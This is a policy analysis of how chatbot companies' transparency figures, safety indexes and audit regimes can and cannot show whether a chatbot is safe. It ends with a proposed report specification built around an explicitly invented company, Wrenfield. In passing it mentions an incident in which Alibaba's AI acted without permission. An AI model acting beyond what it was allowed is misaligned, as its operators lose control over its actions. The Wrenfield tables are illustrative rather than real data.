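### The argument that one chatbot is safer than another

Suppose an assessor sees that chatbot A has fewer bans, CSAM reports and police referrals than chatbot B, and concludes that A is safer. The argument depends on four premises:

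- both companies define what they count in the same way,
- both look equally hard for it,
- the assessor knows how many users or conversations each chatbot has, and can turn the counts into rates,
- the counts include every relevant case the companies dealt with.

An assessor can conclude that a chatbot is safer than it was last year only if the premises needed to compare two companies hold for the two reporting periods. OpenAI warns in its European report that the data "may not be directly comparable across services or reporting periods".

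Definitions differ even for government requests, which are the easiest thing to count. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 22 requests for content or other data and seven preservation requests. Including the preservation requests would raise the total by almost a third, but OpenAI's report for the same period has no row for them, so a fair comparison has to leave them out.

Companies also differ in how actively they look for dangerous users. Microsoft says it occasionally reports a user who seems about to hurt someone, and that it learns of such people from public forum posts, Xbox Live or other customers. OpenAI scans private conversations for signs of danger. If Microsoft reported 20 referrals in a quarter and OpenAI reported 200, the scanning alone could explain the difference.

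Without user numbers, outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT or Claude has more CSAM reports per user. OpenAI sent 8.4 times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026, so its rate was higher only if ChatGPT had less than 8.4 times as many users. The best available evidence is from the EU, where Anthropic said in late 2025 that it had "well below" 45 million monthly users, while ChatGPT's search feature alone had about 120 million. ChatGPT therefore had at least 2.7 times as many EU users as Claude, but the ratio could be 4 or 20. If the worldwide ratio were 4, ChatGPT's rate would be about twice Claude's, and if it were 20, less than half.

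The counts companies choose to publish can also leave out some of the largest totals. Fernández (2026), a government-affairs executive at xAI, told Senator Chuck Grassley in April 2026 that xAI had already sent NCMEC over 127,000 reports that year. OpenAI took six months to send about as many. Someone who read only the companies' transparency pages would have found totals for OpenAI and Anthropic but none for xAI, and might have concluded that Grok had the smallest problem.

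A missing figure is easy to mistake for a zero. In its European report, OpenAI leaves a field blank if it doesn't apply and enters zero if nothing happened. Every company could easily do the same. But even a true zero may reveal little about what happened on a service. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC's CyberTipline, but just over 300 of them sent reports in 2025. It is unlikely that all the others had no abuse material on their services.

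Even if all four premises held, the assessor could conclude only that fewer of A's users misbehave. That might be because of who uses A, for example if it is a chatbot for accountants. The assessor would also learn little about harm to users who follow the rules, such as the deaths alleged in the Character.AI lawsuits that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers cite.

### Comparing a company with itself

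Comparing one company's figures over time is safer than comparing different companies, because a company's definitions and methods usually change less from year to year than they differ from a competitor's. But these comparisons can still fail when a company changes what it counts, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it switched from pieces of abuse content to reports.

xAI's figures show how many explanations a single rise can have. It sent over 135,000 reports to NCMEC in 2025, or about 370 a day, and then roughly 1,130 a day until 22 April 2026. Grok's users may have become three times as abusive, and the January wave of sexualised images makes some increase plausible. But Fernández also mentions sustained investment in detection, which would raise the count by itself.

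A third possible explanation is that xAI resubmitted earlier reports. NCMEC complained in late 2025 that xAI's reports lacked useful details, and by 10 January xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. Fernández doesn't say whether the totals include these. If the 2026 total includes them all, at one report per user, the daily rate without them would be about 880, still more than twice the 2025 rate. Resubmission alone therefore probably can't explain the rise, but the figures don't show how much of the rest was due to abuse.

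The same caution applies to figures for the whole industry. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is a 55% rise, but if the number of AI users grew faster, recorded incidents per user fell.

### Why looking harder makes a company look worse

Better detection raises a company's counts, so companies have a reason not to look for problems if the public treats high counts as a sign of danger.

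Amazon is the clearest example. Its AI division sent NCMEC 30,759 reports in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025, when it was scanning training data. Pfefferkorn worried that people would conclude that Amazon's models were uniquely prone to generating child sexual abuse images and choose other tools for the wrong reason. Amazon deserves criticism for sending so many false reports, but it would have looked much better if it hadn't scanned the data at all.

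High counts can also attract political attention. In a letter to Elon Musk, Grassley (2026) wrote that xAI was one of eight companies that together accounted for 81% of CyberTipline reports in 2025. xAI's own share was about 0.6%. Grassley's main complaint, however, was that reports lacked the data police need, which a company can fix without sending fewer reports.

It is hard to know how much this incentive affects what companies do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes more generally that AI companies lack incentives to be highly transparent. But Anthropic voluntarily published its figure of 11.4 million bans, and the number of CSAM reports from OpenAI has kept rising. Companies also have reasons to look carefully for abuse, such as avoiding lawsuits and the embarrassment of failing to detect a user who later commits murder. There is no public evidence that a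 chatbot company has weakened its detection to improve its figures, though outsiders would struggle to notice if one had.

Prevalence sampling can reduce the problem. Suppose two chatbots each have 10 million users, including 10,000 fraudsters. One company searches hard for the fraudsters and the other doesn't, and the fraudsters they ban don't return.

| | Strict company | Lax company |
|---|---|---|
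| Fraudsters at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudsters banned | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudsters remaining | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Fraudsters expected in a random sample of 100,000 remaining users | 20 | 80 |

The strict company looks four times as bad when judged by its ban count, but four times as good when judged by the prevalence of fraud among its remaining users. Publishing prevalence would therefore make its enforcement count in its favor.

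The reward depends on reviewers at both companies applying the same rules to the sample, because a lax company could apply its lax rules to the sample too and find 10 fraudsters instead of 80. The comparison also fails if only one company publishes an estimate, as with OpenAI's figures on suicidal users.

Fixed test sets avoid some of these difficulties because outsiders can run them without a company's help. Testers send the same prompts to every chatbot and grade the answers by the same rules. If one chatbot writes 20 of 1,000 requested scam emails and another writes 200, the difference doesn't depend on how hard either company looks for scammers. Testers can also repeat the test a year later to see whether a chatbot has improved.

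A test set measures only how a model answers, not whether the company catches people who ask harmful questions. Developers can also train a model on published test questions, so testers need to keep some questions secret. Stanford HAI notes that almost all leading developers publish results on capability tests, while results on tests of responsible behaviour remain sparse.

### How two indexes score the companies

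The best-known comparisons of AI companies are the Future of Life Institute's index and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Both use published disclosures, but they score companies on different criteria.

The Future of Life Institute's latest edition, from July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, from A+ to F. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI scored 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33.

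Two of the 37 indicators directly concern incidents. One covers whether companies commit to reporting serious incidents and have published any reports, and is in a domain of ten indicators on sharing information. The other, new in this edition, covers publicly reported harms and how each company responded, and is one of nine indicators of current harms. The experts could weight indicators as they liked, but with equal weights the two would make up only about 3.5% of the overall score, so outsiders can infer little about a company's record on incidents from its rank.

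In its evidence on incident reporting, the Institute credits Anthropic for publishing its numbers of bans, appeals, CSAM reports and police requests. The Institute doesn't say what a good number would be, so Anthropic would presumably get the same credit for one million bans as for 11 million. In OpenAI's entry, the Institute leaves out the company's counts of government requests and CSAM reports, although OpenAI had been publishing such figures for years. It does include OpenAI's survey response that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

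The indicator also covers information that companies share only with each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to exchange information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had done so, but didn't say which companies had shared what. Exchanging this information may well make the models safer, but the public learns almost nothing from it.

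Companies could easily score worse on the indicator for publicly reported harms just because they are famous or open. The Institute reduces this problem by also grading how companies respond to incidents. Its reviewers noted an incident in which Alibaba's AI acted without permission, but gave the company credit for having "properly addressed it". Staying quiet doesn't guarantee a good grade, because the current harms domain also includes fixed test sets. DeepSeek and Mistral did badly on those, and got a D- and an F for the domain.

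The Institute's index rewards both disclosure and safety, and its grades can't always separate the two. The Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, since companies control what they disclose. Its reviewers disagreed about how to handle this when they graded companies on their treatment of whistleblowers. Some found too little information to evaluate DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

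Stanford's index scores companies on disclosure to encourage them to be more open. The 2025 edition scores 13 companies out of 100. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives the average score as 40, well down from the year before.

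A developer can score well on this index by being candid about a dangerous model. The index also covers many subjects that have little to do with moderation, such as training data and environmental impact. It assesses one main model per company, such as OpenAI's o3, but bans and police requests concern a whole service, which may run several models, so they are hard to assess this way.

Still, the lowest scores are informative. xAI scored 14 out of 100, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says the company shared nothing about its models' risks or what it does to reduce them. All 13 companies disclosed little or nothing about their models' effects on society, the area where figures on incidents and enforcement would be most useful.

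### What the figures do support

The published figures are good evidence of how much governments want chatbot data. Government requests to OpenAI rose by 157% in half a year, from 309 in late 2025 to 794 in early 2026, and growth in users probably explains only part of this. The number of European users of ChatGPT's search feature grew by 54% in the year to September 2026. This is only a rough guide to growth in ChatGPT's users worldwide, but the difference in growth rates is so large that requests per user almost certainly rose.

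The mix of requests has changed much less. Content requests made up 18% of the total in late 2024, 24% a year later and 18% again in early 2026. Most requests are still for account details.

Requests also do not appear to have become broader on average. In late 2024, OpenAI disclosed non-content data from an average of 2.7 accounts per successful request, compared with 2.1 a year later. For content, the average fell from 1.7 accounts to 1.4. These averages could include a few very broad requests, but most of the growth came from more requests rather than larger ones.

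Counts can also show that something happened at least a certain number of times, even without a denominator or equal detection effort. OpenAI referred at least 200 users to the police in three months. Anthropic's classifier led to 2,018 reports of suspected abuse material in six months, so the company isn't relying only on lists of known images.

Anthropic has reversed at least 1,000 bans on appeal in every half-year since mid-2024, so a banned user can see that appealing is worth the trouble. The figures don't prove that the appeals process is fair.

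## How the figures can be checked

Nearly all of the figures so far come from the companies they describe. Outsiders can check such figures in four ways:

- **Disclosure:** the company publishes its numbers, and readers look for anything odd.
- **Assurance:** an auditor, often an accounting firm, confirms that the company calculated the numbers correctly by its stated definitions.
- **Audit of practice:** someone tests whether the safeguards work, for example by posing as a fraudster.
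- **Access:** outsiders see the underlying data and draw their own conclusions.

Suppose a chatbot company reports that it banned 6,000 accounts for scams in half a year. The table shows which checks would probably reveal a fault in that figure or in the work behind it.

| Fault | Disclosure | Assurance | Audit of practice | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The breakdown by type of scam adds up to only 5,700 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
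| A faulty program left out a week of bans | Unlikely | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fifth of the banned users did nothing wrong | No | No | Yes | Yes, if outsiders can read the conversations |
| The company missed most of the scammers | No | No | Yes | Yes, with a random sample of accounts |

Readers can find some errors from the published figures alone. For example, Anthropic's categories of CSAM reports don't add up to its total, but only someone with access to its records can find out why.

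Auditors can also use an audit of practice to estimate how many scammers a company misses. If an auditor opens 200 accounts that behave like scammers' and the company bans 60 of them, it catches about 30% of scammers. If the company also reports 6,000 bans for scamming, and all were correct, there were roughly 20,000 scammers in total. Chance alone could put the true number between about 17,000 and 25,000, and it could be higher if real scammers hide better than the auditor does.

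The number of CyberTipline reports is unusually easy to check because NCMEC keeps its own count. Its figure for OpenAI in early 2025 almost exactly matched OpenAI's own, so neither is likely to be badly wrong. Nobody outside the companies keeps a similar count of bans.

### An accounting firm checks Facebook's figures

Social media companies have more experience of outside checks than chatbot companies. In August 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, promised an independent assessment of its enforcement report, which covers moderation on Facebook and Instagram. The accounting firm EY signed its opinion on 6 May 2022.

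EY's opinion, printed in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), covers Meta's figures for October to December 2021. EY found that Meta had calculated them fairly "in all material respects" and that its internal controls were suitably designed. Sarang writes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that the controls were also operating effectively.

Internal controls are routines for catching mistakes before publication. Meta (2022) describes a control in which it computes each figure at least twice, once with its usual measurement system and once with separate scripts, and compares the results. This protects well against a faulty program, but it can't catch an error that both calculations share. If Meta's reviewers had labelled half of all bullying posts as harmless, both programs would have counted those posts as harmless.

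EY also warned that "different but acceptable measurement techniques can result in materially different measurements". Readers therefore couldn't safely compare two companies' figures even if both received a clean opinion.

The same kind of assessment would be useful for a chatbot. An auditor could find out whether Anthropic counts a hold on an organisation as one ban or many, and whether its totals always included bans for using Claude from an unsupported country. The auditor could check both without reading any conversations. But a clean audit opinion would not show that the bans on 11.4 million accounts were justified.

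### Two records of the same decisions

The DSA created another way to check social media companies' figures. Online platforms must send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" for their moderation decisions, and the Commission puts these statements in a public database. Researchers can compare the database with the totals in the platforms' transparency reports.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own reports. All eight platforms met the legal requirements, but most left out important optional details. X had the most inconsistencies. These problems were partly due to the structure of the database, which didn't fully suit what the platforms had to report.

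Some companies' transparency reports contradicted their database entries on automation. X's reports described some automated moderation, but the company recorded no automated actions in the database, according to a review of earlier studies in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but recorded none in the database. Different teams at each company may have understood "automated" differently. A researcher who used only the database would have concluded that people took part in every decision on all three platforms.

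*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that inconsistencies persisted despite the common templates introduced in 2025. It compared the number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, which should in principle be the same in both records. It also compared the share of those actions that were fully automated, using Cohen's h, a statistic that gives more weight to gaps near 0% or 100%. The gap between 0% and 10% scores 0.64, while the gap between 45% and 55% scores 0.20. This weighting suits the problem because a platform that records no automation at all has made a worse error than one whose figure is slightly off.

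This method can find only contradictions between the two records, because both come from the same company. Most platforms in the 2026 study listed none of their own actions as explicitly based on illegality in either record. The records agree, but that doesn't show that the platforms found nothing illegal.

The method may not work for ChatGPT at all. Online platforms must send statements to the database, but the Commission has designated ChatGPT a search engine. Much of OpenAI's moderation may therefore never appear in the database, and researchers would have only OpenAI's own totals for it.

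### Australia's compulsory questions

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order companies to explain how they meet the government's safety expectations. The orders can be one-off or recurring, and companies that don't comply can face civil penalties, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*.

On 16 October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent one-off notices to the makers of the companion chatbots Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It asked about age checks, enforcement of the companies' rules, staffing, the AI models behind each service, safety testing, and the filtering of users' messages and the chatbots' replies from July to September 2025.

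The table gives some of the figures from eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which the regulator published in March 2026. The figures for reports are worldwide and count only those that the company confirmed as breaches of its rules. A dash means that Chub AI's terms of service didn't mention the subject.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
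| Staff responsible for trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports of child sexual exploitation | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Reports of pornography | 3,164 | 504 | – | 0 |
| Reports about self-harm | 642 | 28 | – | 2 |
| Directed users to help after detecting self-harm in prompts | Yes | No | No | No |

Of the four companies, only Character.AI appears in the earlier comparison, where a search found no published figures from it on any subject. The notices therefore produced figures that it had not disclosed voluntarily.

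Character.AI confirmed about 190 times as many reports of child exploitation as Chai, a gap that is probably too large for popularity to explain. In a survey by eSafety, 5% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used Character.AI and 1% had used Chai. The comparison is rough, because the survey covers only Australian children and the reports come from users everywhere. Chai also doesn't let users upload images to chats. But its low count may partly mean that few users managed to report anything, and it has since upgraded its reporting system.

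Some of the companies' answers about what they did are more alarming than the numbers. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked it for child abuse material. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported such material to the police or NCMEC. Chub AI blocked some companions in Australia, but showed users who searched for them a message that included "Please use a VPN".

The regulator also asked for the error rate of each detection tool. Chub AI had none. Nomi had once known the rates for some tools but no longer recorded them, and Chai answered only "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said it used other methods, including prevalence testing and measuring precision and recall, so it already collects some of the figures that would be most useful in a transparency report. At least two of the other companies would have to start measuring error rates before they could publish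 them.

The notices compelled companies to disclose information, but they were not an audit, because the regulator did not test the companies' claims. For example, eSafety lists Chai among the companies that didn't direct users to help when they detected self-harm, but Chai stated that it used a separate model to answer such messages with "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". The model may have comforted users without giving them a hotline number. A few test conversations would have shown whether it did.

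Even without tests, the notices may have changed what the companies do. eSafety reports that Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and closed its chats to under-18s there, Chai ended free access, and Chub AI withdrew from the country. But the companies also had another reason to act. New Australian rules on age-restricted material took effect in March 2026, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaching a direction to comply.

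### California's SB 1119

California will require audits under SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). SB 1119 uses the same definition of a companion chatbot as SB 243, the law on crisis referrals, so it probably covers ChatGPT too.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets three main dates for operators that let children use their chatbots:

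- **1 July 2027:** from this date, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce them.
- **1 January 2028:** by this date, the attorney general must open a channel for complaints about companion chatbots, and operators must have tested whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.
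- **1 January 2029:** by this date, operators of existing chatbots must have had their first independent child-safety audit. They must repeat it every two years, and also before any substantial change that their own risk assessment shows would increase the danger to children.

The auditor must report whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and must include documentation of how the operator's safeguards performed in tests. The law doesn't require the auditor to run new tests, such as posing as a 14-year-old, or to verify the number of bans or crisis referrals.

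The public will see little of the audit's results. The operator keeps the full report. The operator, not the auditor, must send the attorney general a summary and post a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can demand the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential. One of the operator's officers must attest that the summary sent to the attorney general is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury.

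An earlier draft would have made much more information public. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the June version required annual audits, gave qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, and required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits from 2028. Successive summaries of the bill on the CalMatters website (2026) show that legislators later removed the annual report requirement. Some descriptions of the law still mention the report, including the one above the text on GovBuddy.

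Legislators also removed a requirement that risk assessments consider "empirical data from actual use". This may be the greatest loss for anyone interested in the figures, because such data could have shown how often children came to harm. The final version requires a summary of the operator's evaluations, which the operator can carry out before any child has used the chatbot.

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, which differ on auditors' independence. The first bars financial ties between auditor and operator, forbids payment that depends on the result, and requires the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury. But it applies only if AB 1405, a separate bill on registering AI auditors, fails to take effect by January 2027. AB 1405 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so the second version, which has none of these rules, will probably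 apply. Presumably legislators expected AB 1405 to cover auditors' conduct instead.

Until 2032, California exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits. A startup group had complained that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on small companies, which is a reasonable concern for a company like Nomi, with seven staff. But Australia's regulator found some of the weakest safeguards at such small companies. Nomi will probably be exempt from California's audits, while OpenAI probably won't be, though Nomi would still have to assess its risks if it let children in the state use its chatbot.

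A less prominent clause on keeping records may help investigators more than the audits. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. A court or regulator could then compare the company's account with what the chatbot wrote.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the two companies with the most detailed figures also gave outsiders access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

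In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is part of a voluntary accord the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors a month before they know the standards.

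California has passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney.

The embedded evaluators seem unlikely to check transparency reports. METR is known for measuring what models can do without human help, Apollo for testing whether they deceive people, and Goodfire for studying their internal workings. These skills would be valuable in investigating an incident like the Hugging Face hack, but checking whether Anthropic banned the right people, or whether ChatGPT recognises a suicidal teenager, would require experienced moderators and clinicians. Anthropic and OpenAI could widen the evaluators' work to include such questions, or invite other groups to answer them.

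It is too early to tell whether the auditors hired under the White House accord will look at harm to consumers. The independent audits that ChatGPT faces under the DSA are the best prospect for checking enforcement figures, because they should cover OpenAI's duty to publish moderation reports. The audits would still leave out users outside the European Union.

### Independence, secrecy and privacy

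When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may worry that finding serious faults will lose it the next contract, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors or making companies change them every few years. Embedded evaluators face a similar pressure because they need the company's permission to be there. Anthropic's comparison of them with bank examiners overstates their independence, since bank examiners work for the regulator and a bank can't remove them.

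There are good reasons to keep parts of an audit secret. A list of prompts that get past a filter would help people who want to abuse the chatbot, and staff may speak more frankly to an auditor if their words won't be published. SB 1119 gives a different reason, which is to protect the companies' proprietary information.

None of these reasons justifies hiding the results altogether. An auditor could report that a chatbot failed to suggest a hotline in 12 of 200 test conversations without revealing the prompts or how the filter works. The Australian regulator withheld some sensitive details but named the companies that didn't check their chatbots' answers for abuse material. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay is reasonable when a report describes an unfixed security flaw, but much less reasonable when it contains an embarrassing statistic.

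Users' privacy is a stronger objection to outside access, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend. But auditors need few conversations to check bans. If about 5% of Anthropic's bans were mistaken, a random sample of roughly 1,800 bans would usually be enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. That sample would be about one in 6,300 of the bans from early 2026. The auditors could read the cases on the company's premises without taking copies, and SB 1119 explicitly lets operators impose such conditions.

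Sampling ordinary conversations to find cases a company missed is more intrusive. Test accounts avoid this because the auditor writes the user's half of every conversation. They can show how often the company would catch a problem, but not how common it is among real users.

Test accounts are of little use for checking figures on child sexual abuse images, because possessing such images is a crime in the US, even for an auditor. An auditor could instead compare the company's records of hash matches with the reports it sent, and ask NCMEC how many of those reports turned out to be wrong. Amazon's million false alarms would have been an obvious case to check this way.

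## What an annual report should contain

A useful annual report would let readers work out whether a chatbot has become safer since the previous year. It needs counts, the totals to divide them by, error rates, and definitions, with any changes to the definitions explained.

### Proposals since 2016

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed proposal for AI developers. It derives six principles from social media companies' reports. The better reports already follow three of them by putting everything in one place, keeping a fixed structure and explaining the context of the numbers. Most don't follow the other three, which are that someone outside the company should choose the contents, all companies should use the same format, and each figure should be published with the method used to produce it.

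They also propose 100 indicators, including government inquiries, enforcement of usage policies and appeals. Most of the others cover how a developer built, tested and released a model, so their principles are more useful here than their list. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) came with reports on individual developers, which its researchers called "rudimentary". It advised developers to copy how social media companies handle appeals and how they report rule violations and government requests.

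In the 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want companies to publish, for each kind of harmful output, a definition, the detection method, how often it occurred, and how well enforcement and safeguards worked. They include harm to people who have broken no rule, such as someone who gets bad medical advice.

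*The Transparency Reporting Toolkit* (Woolery, Budish and Bankston, 2016) is still the most precise guide to reporting government requests. New America, which helped produce it, later released a second toolkit on content removal. In *Announcing OTI’s New Transparency Reporting Toolkit Focused on Content Takedowns*, New America complained that many companies published nothing or covered only a few types of removal.

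Several newer proposals deal with generative AI or chatbots in particular:

- The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* (2026), from an industry group, covers child sexual exploitation.
- Owen, in *Four things to watch out for in the Online Harms Act 2.0* (2026), argues that a chatbot report should describe the model's behaviour: what the company tested before release, how often the model failed, and what it did when a conversation became dangerous.
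- JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), by a Virginia legislative commission, compares two state bills that the legislature sent it for study.
- IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, from Singapore, proposes an "info card" for users, which the company publishes by launch and keeps up to date.

The proposals differ on who should choose the figures. Bommasani and colleagues want outsiders to do it, because companies can otherwise report only what suits them. The Tech Coalition, which its member companies fund, offers flexible guidance and accepts that some figures won't be relevant or possible for every service. An outside list is better, since readers can't compare companies that each choose their own figures. If a company can't or won't publish something, Bommasani and colleagues say it should keep the empty field in the report and, when possible, explain why.

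Proposals also differ on whether a company should estimate what exists as well as count what it finds. The Tech Coalition's three core figures are the abuse identified, the accounts identified and the reports sent to authorities. Bommasani and colleagues and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay also call for estimates from random samples. A good report needs both, because the difference between them shows how much the company misses.

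Woolery and colleagues recommend reporting every six months. They think a shorter interval leaves too little time to prepare, and a longer one makes the data stale and trends hard to see. One of the Virginia bills, HB 635, would require some figures every quarter. The report specified here is annual, but it should show its counts for each half-year in separate columns.

### The specification

| Heading | Unit | Breakdown | Question it answers |
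|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products and dates covered | Products included and left out; features launched during the year | Which services do the figures describe? |
| Definitions and changes | Each changed definition, with its date | Old and new figures for both years | Did a figure move because the company counts differently? |
| Users and conversations | Average monthly users; conversations in the year | Country, language, adults and under-18s, product | What total should readers divide each count by? |
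| Government requests | Requests acted on; accounts disclosed | Country, legal process, outcome, notice to the user; bulk orders | How much data do authorities get, and on what legal basis? |
| Police referrals | Accounts referred | Country, type of danger, outcome; accounts considered but not referred | Does the company report dangerous users without reporting many harmless ones? |
| Enforcement and appeals | Accounts warned, suspended and banned; appeals decided | Rule broken, country, detection method, result of appeal | Whom does the company punish, and does it correct its mistakes? |
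| CSAM | Reports, accounts and files, each counted separately | Known uploads, new uploads, attempts to generate and the model's response | Do users upload abuse material, or does the model produce it? |
| Incidents | Events | Harm, near miss or hazard; type; days until discovery and until disclosure | What went wrong, and how quickly did the company notice? |
| Users in crisis | Share of monthly users, with a margin of error; people who got a crisis referral | Type of crisis, adults and under-18s | How many people are in crisis, and how many of them get a referral? |
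| Error rates | Mistakes per 100 cases in a random sample | Wrongful bans, missed violations, wrongful refusals, harmful answers; language | How often are the staff, the software and the model wrong? |
| Staffing and automation | Full-time reviewers; share of decisions made by software alone | Task and language | Does the company have enough people to check its software? |
| Outside checks | Each figure that an outsider checked | Who checked it, how, and with what result | Which figures can readers rely on? |

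Woolery and colleagues urge companies above all to "be clear about what you are reporting on". They also recommend exact numbers, zeros where nothing happened, and a data file that researchers can download.

Their advice on government requests is detailed enough to adopt almost unchanged. They sort results into requests rejected, requests for which the company had no data, disclosures of non-content data only, and disclosures of content. If the police correct a rejected request and send it again, the company counts it as a new request, so the first rejection stays in the record. Their definition of an emergency request excludes reports that a company makes unprompted, which belong under police referrals.

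They also want companies to count "selectors", the search terms in a request, such as a name or an email address. In a reverse prompt warrant, the selector would be the prompt, which might match thousands of accounts. EFF asks chatbot companies to count bulk orders separately for similar reasons. Companies may disagree about what counts as "bulk", so each should also publish the largest number of accounts it disclosed in response to one request.

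For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the Tech Coalition suggests counting what a company finds in training data or during its own tests separately from cases involving users. That separation would have prevented much of the confusion over Amazon's million reports. The specification also separates uploads of CSAM from attempts to generate it, which OpenAI combines in one total.

Reviewers' languages matter because a company may moderate well in English and hardly at all in other languages. Bommasani and colleagues cite an early DSA report in which X listed more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English and at most two for each of several other languages, including Polish, Italian and Dutch.

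### A report from an invented company

Wrenfield is an invented company whose chatbot has 50 million monthly users. Its report for 2026 includes these figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly users | 40 million | 50 million |
| Conversations | 9.6 billion | 12 billion |
| Government requests acted on | 80 | 120 |
| Requests that led to disclosure of content | 20 | 31 |
| Accounts referred to the police | 48 | 60 |
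| Accounts banned | 300,000 | 330,000 |
| Appeals decided | 16,000 | 18,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Wrongful bans in a random sample of 2,000 | 3% | 3% |
| CyberTipline reports | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Reports about attempts to generate CSAM | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Incidents that caused harm | 5 | 6 |
| Near misses | 8 | 21 |
| Median days from an incident to its discovery | 40 | 9 |
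| Users showing signs of suicidal planning in an average month | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Share of those users who got a crisis referral | 60% | 70% |
| All people who got a crisis referral in an average month | 60,000 | 110,000 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Harmful requests that the model answered | 4% | 6% |
| Full-time reviewers | 80 | 90 |
| Bans decided by software alone | 90% | 92% |

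The report covers Wrenfield's app and website but not other companies' products built on its model. An accounting firm checked the counts of requests, bans and CyberTipline reports, but nobody outside the company checked the estimates based on samples.

Wrenfield changed its definition of a ban in January 2026. It previously counted accounts that its software closed within an hour of sign-up, nearly all of which were opened by scripts. It now lists those accounts separately and has restated its 2025 figures.

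| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans under the old definition | 900,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Accounts closed within an hour of sign-up | 600,000 | 1,170,000 |
| Bans under the new definition | 300,000 | 330,000 |
| Bans per 1,000 monthly users, new definition | 7.5 | 6.6 |

Bans rose by 67% under the old definition and by 10% under the new one. The number of users grew by more than 10%, so the ban rate under the new definition fell by 12%. Without the restatement, a reader would compare the 900,000 bans in last year's report with the 330,000 in this one and conclude that bans had fallen by 63%.

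The last table shows, step by step, what happened to every account that Wrenfield's software flagged in 2026 for possible violence against others. The steps are similar to those OpenAI describes for its own process.

| Step | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 200,000 |
| Dismissed by a second automated check | 150,000 |
| Read by a reviewer | 50,000 |
| No violation found | 42,000 |
| Warned | 6,000 |
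| Banned | 2,000 |
| Banned and assessed for a police referral | 400 |
| Assessed but not referred | 340 |
| Referred to the police | 60 |
| Police found a real threat | 18 |
| Police found no threat | 15 |
| Police could not tell | 7 |
| Police did not reply | 20 |

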